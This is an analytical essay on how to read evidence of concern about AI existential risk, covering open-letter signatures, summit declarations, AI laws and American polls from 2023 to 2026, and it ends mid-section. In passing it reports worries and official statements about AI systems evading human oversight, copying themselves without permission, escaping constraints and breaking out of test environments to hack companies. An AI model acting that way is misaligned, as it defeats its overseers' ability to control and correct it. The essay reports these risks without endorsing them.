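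The views of people who have heard little about the subject seem easier to change. At the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, views shifted most among people who had heard only a little about the arguments before. This evidence is weak because the audience was small and self-selected, but it fits with the collaboration's results if arguments mostly affect people who haven't yet formed a view.

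Friends and colleagues may influence both what people know and what they fear. In the collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Someone who joins a group of worried researchers will learn the term "instrumental convergence" and come to share some of their worry, even if learning the term did nothing to cause the worry.

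Experts can also know an idea without knowing its name. Most of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. Many of the experts who look uninformed on this test may have met the argument under another name or worked it out for themselves.

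## Counting signatures on public statements

Most of the experts in these surveys answered anonymously, whereas people who sign open letters usually do so by name. Signatures are therefore evidence of what people are willing to say publicly more than of what they believe.

The five statements on AI that have drawn the most attention each had a different text, so their signature counts should not be read as rounds of a single survey. The 2015 letter received about 11,000 signatures, the March 2023 letter 32,000 and the October 2025 call 134,000. Only the shortest of the five, from May 2023, has the word "extinction" in the text itself.

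### The five texts

Signers of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, agreed that research on making AI robust and beneficial is "both important and timely". The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" without naming any. Its signers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, but also Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and a sceptic about existential risk; Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Thomas Dietterich, who eight years later turned down the AI Impacts survey because of its "AI-doomer" perspective. Signing the letter is therefore almost no evidence of concern about existential risk.

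The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter lists loss of control of civilisation among the possible risks, along with propaganda and job losses. Someone could sign because they were worried about propaganda or jobs, even if they thought the idea of losing control of civilisation was absurd.

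The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* came two months later. It states that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it proposes no policy. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta.

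The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It mentions possible human extinction only in an introduction above the text, in a list that also includes economic obsolescence and lost freedoms. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signers, who ranged from Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

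Employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

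| Statement | Organiser | What people signed | Signatures | Who could sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Research on robust and beneficial AI is important | Over 70 at launch, later 11,251 | Experts first, then anyone |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Pause the largest training runs for six months | Over 1,100 at launch, later 31,810 | Anyone |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | The risk of extinction should be a global priority | Hundreds at launch | AI experts and public figures |
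| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Over 700 at launch, later 134,015 | Public figures first, then anyone |
| July 2026 | Employees, with two nonprofits | Build the tools to pace AI development | 1,134 at launch, 1,324 five days later | Employees of leading AI companies |

News reports are less reliable than the texts of the statements. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes a request to slow AI down, but the July 2026 signers asked only for the means to do so later. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) replaces superintelligence with AGI, which would make the ban much broader. The organisers' own pages can also be misleading about dates. The Future of Life Institute's website dates the 2015 letter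 to October of that year, nine months after its release, and the superintelligence statement to a month before its launch.

### What a signature shows

A signature shows that someone was willing to put their name to a statement. Like agreement in a survey, it doesn't show how likely they think the outcome is or what they consider most important. People who put the risk of extinction at 1% and at 50% could both sign the May 2023 statement in good conscience. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed it, but that doesn't mean he now puts AI ahead of climate change.

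People can sign the same text while disagreeing about what it recommends. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed *Pacing the Frontier* and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google also signed, though The Decoder quotes him as calling deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the policy analyst Peter Wildeford said that many of the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause.

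People who sign a mild statement can also hold stronger views than it expresses. Jacob Coxon signed the July statement six weeks before he left Anthropic and gave a far starker warning.

A missing signature is even weaker evidence of a person's views than a signature is. Bill Gates didn't sign the pause letter because he didn't think that asking one group to stop would solve the problem. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, didn't sign it either, and complained that it lacked technical nuance. Both signed the extinction statement nine weeks later. It's much more likely that they had objected to the pause and not to the concern about AI than that their estimates of the danger rose in those weeks.

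akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), a copy of the list from launch day, has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. The anonymous signatures, about a quarter of the total, don't count as public expression in the sense used here. They do suggest that some employees agreed with the text but thought it unwise to say so openly.

### The missing denominator

The May 2023 statement had just over 100 AI professors among its signers at launch. That autumn, AI Impacts contacted roughly 20,000 authors for its survey. Dividing one by the other gives

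100 / 20,000 = 0.5%

Yet 38% to 51% of those who answered the survey, depending on the question, gave AI catastrophe at least a 10% chance. These figures don't show that only one AI researcher in 200 is worried, or that the survey exaggerated concern by a factor of 76 to 102.

The two groups only partly overlap. The 20,000 authors included doctoral students and company researchers, who couldn't have been among the 100 professors however worried they were. Some of the professors had probably not published in the six venues that AI Impacts used. If one author in ten was a professor, which is only a guess, the denominator should be about 2,000, and the share rises from 0.5% to 5%. Because the result depends so heavily on that guess, there is good reason not to quote either percentage.

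The larger problem is that agreeing with a statement is only one of the steps towards signing it:

signatures = people in the field × share who agree × share of those who get the chance to sign × share of those who then do

Suppose 38% of the 20,000 authors, or 7,600 people, agreed with the extinction statement. If the organisers reached one in twenty of those people and a quarter of those reached signed, they would get about 100 signatures. If only 5% agreed, or 1,000 people, the organisers would get the same number if they reached one in five and half of those signed. Both scenarios are believable, so we can't work out from the count whether 5% or 38% of the field agreed.

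We can't predict the number of signatures from the survey either. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% may not sign because they dislike publicity or object to the comparison with nuclear war, while another who puts it at 2% may sign happily.

A petition can be treated as a survey in which "yes" is the only possible answer, so people who refused to sign can't be distinguished from people who never heard of it. In the worst-case formula used earlier for the AI Impacts survey, the share of respondents who agree is then 100%, and the true share could be anywhere from the response rate to 100%. If 100 people out of 20,000 sign, the true share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 100%.

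Far more people can agree with a statement than sign it. The extinction statement launched with hundreds of signatures, but 70% of American voters agreed with it in the 2023 poll mentioned earlier, which amounts to tens of millions of people.

*Pacing the Frontier* is the one statement of the five with a natural denominator, because only employees of certain companies could sign. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask, who took staff numbers from LinkedIn:

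| Company | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are more useful than a bare total, but they still don't show that 96% of staff disagreed. The Google row also seems to divide signers from all of Google, including its cloud business, by the staff of DeepMind alone, which would make the 1.9% figure too high. The signers weren't all researchers either, and include a recruiter and several people in sales.

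### How wording widens support

The AI researcher David Krueger suggested a single sentence for the May 2023 statement because it could draw broader agreement than a letter, in which every extra claim gives somebody a reason not to sign. The pause letter runs to several paragraphs and makes a specific demand, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that leaders of AI companies, apart from Elon Musk, did not sign it. Leaders of the top three companies then signed the sentence about extinction, which made no specific demand of them. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a request for tools that his company might one day have to use. Heads of leading AI companies have signed statements acknowledging a grave risk and supporting preparations for it, but have hardly ever signed calls for an immediate halt to their own work.

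thezvi, who supports *Pacing the Frontier*, credits its success to careful wording. The text separates preparing to act from acting now, replaces "pause" with "pacing", and leaves out the full extent of the existential threat. People could therefore sign without accepting any particular view of the danger.

In comments that thezvi quotes, Nate Soares criticizes the phrase "address emerging risks" for the same vagueness. He suspects that readers will think of AI models breaking out of test environments to hack other companies, while many signers have in mind machines that replace humanity. If he is right, the statement understates what some of its signers believe. But it must also have attracted people who were thinking only of hacking. The signature count doesn't show how many signers belong to each group, so the statement is good evidence of worry about the speed of AI development but weaker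 evidence of worry about extinction.

### How organisers and famous names drive totals

More than 700 people had signed the superintelligence statement when it launched on 22 October 2025, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). By that evening the Future of Life Institute was advertising more than 15,000 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000. One undated copy of the statement's page shows 71,390, while the institute's list of letters shows 134,015. The count grew about 190-fold because the organisers had opened the form to the public and more people found it, not because opposition to superintelligence grew that much.

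The 2015 letter's signature count grew in much the same way. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers in January. The magazine reprint, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), gives nearly 7,000. The organiser's page has "over 8,000" in its text and 11,251 on its counter. Any of these could be the right number to quote if it comes with a date and a description of who was counted.

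Famous signers probably attract more signatures, since journalists put them in headlines and readers then find the form through the coverage. Kahn (2023), *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, is a typical example. A newer petition, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for a global slowdown and recruits through video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them. If one subscriber in a thousand signed, it would collect 300,000 names, over twice as many as the superintelligence statement, but that count would mostly measure the creators' reach.

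Open forms also attract false entries. The pause letter's early list included people who had not signed it, and its page still invites anyone added in error to get in touch. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signers by email or personal contact, which makes its list shorter but more trustworthy.

Counting only letters that express alarm also gives a lopsided picture. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, a group of companies published a letter defending AI models that anyone can download and modify. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and, later, OpenAI. These are companies, not people, so the 235 can't be compared with the 1,324. The two letters also don't directly contradict each other, and OpenAI endorsed both.

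### The charge of self-interest

Critics who suspect AI companies of frightening people to gain publicity and favourable regulation suspect the same of the company leaders who sign these statements. After the May 2023 statement, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru objected that the alarm was coming from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies".

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, repeated the charge in 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes him as writing of the company leaders that "They could just stop". According to the statement, competition punishes any company that slows down alone. That explains why a worried executive might keep going, but an unworried executive would give the same reason.

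In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, rejects the accusation that signatories have hidden motives. He writes that everyone he knows on the list is sincere, and he suspects that critics look for hidden motives because the alternative would disturb them. His account is some evidence of his colleagues' sincerity, but his theory about the critics, like their theory about him, guesses at motives instead of answering the argument.

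A better test is to exclude signers with a commercial stake and see who is left. For the May 2023 statement, that leaves Hinton, Bengio, most of the professors and various scholars of climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Few of them had an AI product to sell. The superintelligence statement also does well, since its signers want to ban what the companies are trying to build. The test would exclude every signer of *Pacing the Frontier*, because they all work for AI companies and many presumably own shares in them.

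A signature from a Meta employee is probably stronger evidence of conviction than one from an Anthropic employee. Nearly half of the launch-day signers worked at Anthropic, which endorsed the appeal and whose chief executive had signed it, so signing there took little courage and some staff may have felt they ought to. At Meta, 62 people signed, including the chief scientist, although Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival companies' talk of "doom" the same day.

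People can also accuse AI companies of self-interest while fully believing in the risk. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. Its signers include Soares and Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute. McKibben, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's company xAI, also signed it, and all three had signed the extinction statement alongside Amodei in 2023. Executives' self-interest is a reason to give their signatures little weight as evidence of what they believe, but it doesn't justify discounting the professors' signatures or affect whether the risk is real.

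### A checklist for comparing two letters

Going by totals alone, concern about AI collapsed in the spring of 2023, from tens of thousands of signatures on the pause letter to hundreds on the extinction statement. These questions guard against that kind of mistake:

1. What does each text commit a signer to? Read it on the organiser's page, and check whether it names extinction or disempowerment, some other harm, or only a policy.
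2. Could someone who thinks existential risk is negligible sign it anyway?
3. Who was allowed to sign, and how did they hear about it?
4. On what date did each count apply? Compare launch day with launch day, or the same number of weeks later.
5. Did the organisers confirm identities, and how many signers are anonymous?
6. How many people could have signed? If nobody knows, don't turn the total into a share.
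7. Who remains after removing everyone who stands to gain from the request, or whose employer backed it?
8. Which people signed one letter and refused the other, and did they say why?

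## Grading government statements and laws

An official declaration resembles an open letter in that governments can sign the same text for different reasons. But diplomats negotiate its wording line by line, and legislators can turn similar wording into law, so the exact words are better evidence than the number of signers. A scale with five steps is enough to compare most texts:

| Step | What the text contains |
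|---|---|
| 1. No mention | Nothing about catastrophe, though it may discuss harms such as bias or job losses |
| 2. Catastrophic harm | A warning that AI could do damage on a very large scale |
| 3. Loss of control or extinction | A warning that people could lose control of AI, or that AI could end humanity |
| 4. Stated commitment | A promise of specific action on one of these dangers, which outsiders could later check |
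| 5. Binding duty | A legal obligation that concerns one of these dangers |

A promise or a law reaches the top two steps only if it deals with catastrophe, loss of control or extinction. Without this rule, a law requiring labels on AI-generated pictures would get the highest grade. The third step covers everything from one escaped AI agent to the end of humanity, so every grade should be reported with the wording it is based on.

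Government concern was already above zero on this scale before 2023. The British government wrote in its 2021 National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously.

### The four AI summits

Governments issued joint texts at AI summits in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| Text | Supporters | Notable absences | Decisive words | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
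| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; "unintended issues of control" | 3 |
| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China | "broad range of risks" | 1 |
| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | "evade human oversight" | 4 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States and Britain, which refused | "information integrity" | 1 |
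| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None of the leading AI powers | Neither "risk" nor "safety" appears | 1 |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) reaches step 3 because it mentions problems of control as well as catastrophic harm. It doesn't mention a threat to humanity as a whole, although Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had agreed on a potentially catastrophic risk "to humanity". The declaration's wording would cover an AI-assisted epidemic that killed a million people. The governments also resolved to cooperate on these dangers and "as appropriate act", but that promise is too vague for anyone to check whether they kept it, so the declaration falls short of step 4.

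Six months later in Seoul, ministers were more specific. Their statement, published in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes AI systems that deceive people, get around safeguards or copy themselves without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. This is a task with a deadline, but a strict grader might decide that an ambition isn't a commitment and stop at step 3. Two people should grade each text separately and publish their disagreements.

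The leaders' declaration, issued the day before, contains none of this. A grader could put the Seoul summit at step 1 or step 4 depending on which document they quote.

The Paris statement doesn't include the threshold proposals. It praises the two earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but the only risks it specifies are to information integrity (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

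The United States and Britain refused to sign it, apparently for opposite reasons. The Law Gazette reported a British government spokesperson's complaint that the statement was unclear about global governance and did too little on "harder questions around national security". The American government gave no reason, but BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning to the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". It would therefore be a mistake to count both refusals as a loss of concern. Britain's explanation is less convincing in hindsight, because a year later Britain endorsed a New Delhi text with even less about danger.

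The New Delhi declaration, reproduced in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times. In the 2023 Bletchley declaration, governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks", while a very similar phrase in the New Delhi declaration says only that it "remains important" to deepen their understanding of "the potential security aspects". Of the 28 countries that supported the Bletchley declaration, 26 endorsed the New Delhi one.

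Published counts of supporters vary, as they do for open letters. For the New Delhi declaration, The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88, the embassy's list has 89 entries, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. The counts presumably differ because some supporters joined late.

### Laws and bills

While the summit texts weakened, governments were writing and enforcing laws. The EU AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to test those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

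The Act belongs at step 5, but its link to loss of control is indirect. Its legal definition of systemic risk covers damage to public health, security and fundamental rights, but doesn't mention control. Bletchley's phrase about "unintended issues of control" appears only in the preamble, which explains the law but creates no duties. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice of July 2025 must assess four risks, including loss of control.

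California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more explicit. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several causes, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

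This is also step 5, but the companies write the plans themselves. Fifty casualties is far short of human extinction, so a legislator could support the law without believing that AI might ever threaten humanity.

New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

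An American bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September 2026 has much stronger language. It would permanently ban superintelligence. According to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, the bill's definition covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity", which is close to the standard wording for existential risk. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations.

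The bill would be at step 5 if Congress passed it, but it has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Until it passes, it is evidence only about its sponsors and supporters. Bills therefore need a separate column, because otherwise a single senator could move the United States to the top of the scale by introducing one.

### What the United States and China wrote down

American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in May 2024 but did not hold another for more than two years, as *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. Its first round took place shortly before Xi visited Washington in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

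After the visit, each government published its own version of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They match closely, and both include a dialogue on "risks and benefits", another round in November and a communication channel for incidents. But the American text calls the subject "Super Intelligence (SI)", while the Chinese text calls it "AI".

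"Super intelligence" is the name Trump prefers for AI of any kind. A keyword search of official documents would suggest that American interest in superintelligence rose suddenly that month, even though only the vocabulary had changed. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term. The Chinese government didn't use it in its own text.

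Neither version names a catastrophic danger, so both stay at step 1. The scale measures acknowledgement of the risk, and two governments could want a hotline for AI incidents because of ordinary cyberattacks. Despite its low grade, a hotline might do more good in a crisis than any summit declaration.

China's separate account of the talks has more to grade. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports that Xi wants to keep AI under human control and work with the United States to prevent its misuse. A demand for human control implies that people could lose it, which is enough for step 3 on a generous reading. China had already called for AI to remain under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump, meanwhile, has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

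The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

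Bessent's claim attracted headlines, but the agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), so there is no text to grade. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A careful record would list it as one official's account, separately from the September texts. Even a signed agreement would not necessarily reflect fear of extinction, since generals have ordinary reasons to want a person to approve a missile strike.

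The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, used much starker language that month. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

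The essay is clearly at step 3 and commits nobody to anything. Still, a journal like this would be very unlikely to print such a warning if the Party's leaders thought it absurd. The essay also fits with The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

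### How the grades can mislead

A joint declaration can only be as strong as its most reluctant supporter will accept. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a sentence about loss of control, whatever the others do. The chance that *n* governments all accept it is 0.95ⁿ, which is 24% for Bletchley's 28 countries and about 1% for New Delhi's 87. The sentence would probably disappear from the declarations as the summits grew, even if no government had changed its mind.

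A weak text with 87 supporters is poor evidence that any particular government is unconcerned. However, the number of supporters doesn't fully explain how strong a text is, because the mild Seoul declaration had far fewer than the stronger ministers' statement. Governments also don't decide independently whether to support a text, and hosts can leave out countries that object.

Officials also settle much of the wording before a summit starts. EU member states finished voting to endorse the Paris statement four days before the opening, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that they had a revised New Delhi declaration eight days before that summit. These texts therefore show what governments would accept in the weeks beforehand, and the speeches that made the news had little chance to affect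 them.

The host's choice of subject matters too. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". According to The Week, India moved the focus to economic development and practical uses. (The article also groups Paris with the earlier summits that emphasised the risks of the most advanced AI, but the Paris text doesn't support that.) If Britain had hosted in 2026, the same governments might well have signed a stronger statement.

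Counting mentions of a broad word like "safety" causes a different kind of error, because the word can refer to a chatbot's advice to teenagers or to the survival of humanity. The Paris statement calls for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", so such a count would group it with the Bletchley Declaration. A count can also miss work that continues after a government drops the word. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the institute continued to study whether people could lose control of AI.

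Laws serve several purposes at once. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and provides for a public computing cluster, and the EU wanted one set of AI rules across its single market. Sanders had proposed a tax on the stock of the largest AI companies three months before his superintelligence bill. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes a line from the campaign for the bill that combines "the future of humanity" with a complaint about "Big Tech CEOs". The Associated Press noted that possible 2028 presidential candidates had been rushing out their own AI plans.

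A legislator who votes for such a law may care about any of these things. The law's definitions are usually a better guide than its title or the speeches about it, because they determine which dangers trigger a legal duty.

### Whether official concern rose steadily

Following the same governments from summit to summit removes the effect of changing membership, much as a panel does in a survey:

| Government | Bletchley | Seoul, ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
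|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 4 | Refused | 1 |
| Britain | 3 | 4 | Refused | 1 |
| China | 3 | Absent | 1 | 1 |
| France | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| India | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Eighteen countries and the EU supported all four texts, so the language they endorsed became stronger from 2023 to 2024 and then much weaker. This weakening doesn't show that their officials became less worried in private, because what they were willing to sign depended on what the host offered them.

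Laws seem to have advanced more steadily than summit statements, partly because of the delay between agreeing a law and enforcing it. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, so the fines that became possible in 2026 reflect official concern in 2023 more than in 2026. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, then signed a less strict one, SB 53, a year later. Because he signed it after the Paris summit, SB 53 is better evidence than the EU's timetable that official concern continued after summit language softened.

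The case for a second rise in 2026 rests mostly on the *Qiushi* essay and the Sanders–Casar bill. Both describe a threat to humanity more plainly than any of the summit texts. But neither has legal force, and the laws in force apply to far smaller disasters. A joint American and Chinese text that named loss of control would be much stronger evidence, but the two governments had not published one by early December 2026.

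## Reading a single opinion poll

People who answer an opinion poll have to choose from words someone else wrote, so a change of wording can shift a result by tens of percentage points. American polls from September 2026 illustrate this well because several pollsters asked about AI within about two weeks of each other, soon after AI company staff had publicly warned of extinction.

Public First, a London polling firm, polled first, for Politico, and Quinnipiac and AP-NORC both polled near the end of the month. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the main results of the Politico poll. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives the remaining answers, and the two accounts agree where they overlap. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes AP-NORC's method, and Fortune's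 *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives the exact split.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, small 15%, none 7% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
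| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, online and by phone | Pace of AI development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

CBS News reported on 18 September that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. Such harm could fall far short of threatening human survival. For example, an AI system could harm people by shutting down one hospital's computers.

The margins of error aren't comparable either. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is about 98/√*n* percentage points, which gives 2.2 for the Politico poll and 2.1 for AP-NORC's. Public First reported that same 2.2, but AP-NORC reported 2.9, presumably because it included the extra uncertainty from weighting (counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population). The smaller margin therefore doesn't mean that the Politico poll was better.

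### Concern and likelihood

Quinnipiac asked about concern, which combines how likely people think a danger is, how bad it would be and how much it bothers them. The phrase "could potentially threaten" covers even very unlikely dangers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can truthfully say they are "somewhat concerned", as plenty of people are about plane crashes, and would count towards the 73%.

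Americans also readily say that they are concerned about AI in general. In March, 80% of adults told Quinnipiac so, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Six months later, the figure for human survival was 73%, only seven points lower. Some respondents may have one overall attitude to AI and repeat it for whatever danger the interviewer names. Fewer people express concern about a starker outcome, though. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, even among liberals, 61% were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, compared with Quinnipiac's 73% of all adults for human survival.

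In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of adults worried more about human misuse of AI, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Even if everyone in the 33% was among the 73% concerned about human survival, at least 40% of adults were concerned about survival without choosing autonomous agents as the greater worry. These answers don't support a headline about Americans fearing rogue machines.

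Public First asked how large the risk is, which is closer to a probability. A journalist could still accurately report 17%, 37%, 63% or 78%, depending on how many of the answers they added up. Common Dreams chose 63%, the share who saw at least a moderate risk, and wrote that these people "fear" AI could end humanity. Landymore (2026) went further with the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But people can think a risk is moderate without being afraid of it, let alone terrified.

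"Moderate" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. An AI researcher who puts the risk at 5% might tick "small", "moderate" or "significant", so it would be a mistake to compare the 63% with the 58% of researchers who saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the 17% who chose the top answer meant it literally, about one American adult in six thinks AI is almost certain to destroy humanity, which is puzzling because very few people seem to treat AI as their country's biggest problem.

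### Ranking against other problems

Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list of answers, so people have to think of one themselves. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by phone from 1 to 19 July, and 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living.

Gallup has no category for AI. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology", which received less than 0.5%, or about five people at most. Gallup may have put some answers about AI under unemployment (1%) or other non-economic problems (4%). Even if every answer in these three categories were about AI, the total would be under 6%.

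The large gap between this result and the 73% doesn't show that the concern is fake. Gallup finished its interviews two days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, and well before the September warnings, so the share may have risen since. The words "this country" and "today" also make people less likely to name a future threat to the whole world. In the same survey, only 1% named the environment, pollution or climate change, but that doesn't mean 99% of Americans are unconcerned about the climate.

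Far more people pick AI when a poll gives them a list of issues. In October, AP-NORC asked about voting issues and let people choose several, and 35% picked AI. The summer's news may also have raised that figure, so the list may not explain the whole difference from Gallup's result. AI was still far from the top. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation had led its ranking for four years and became even more important that month.

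One person can easily give both kinds of answer. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, said in a story published by Fortune that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everyone, and said he didn't know where AI would end up. An interviewer who asked for his greatest worry would have recorded jobs, but might well have recorded him as concerned about human survival if asked about that instead.

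### Support for a policy

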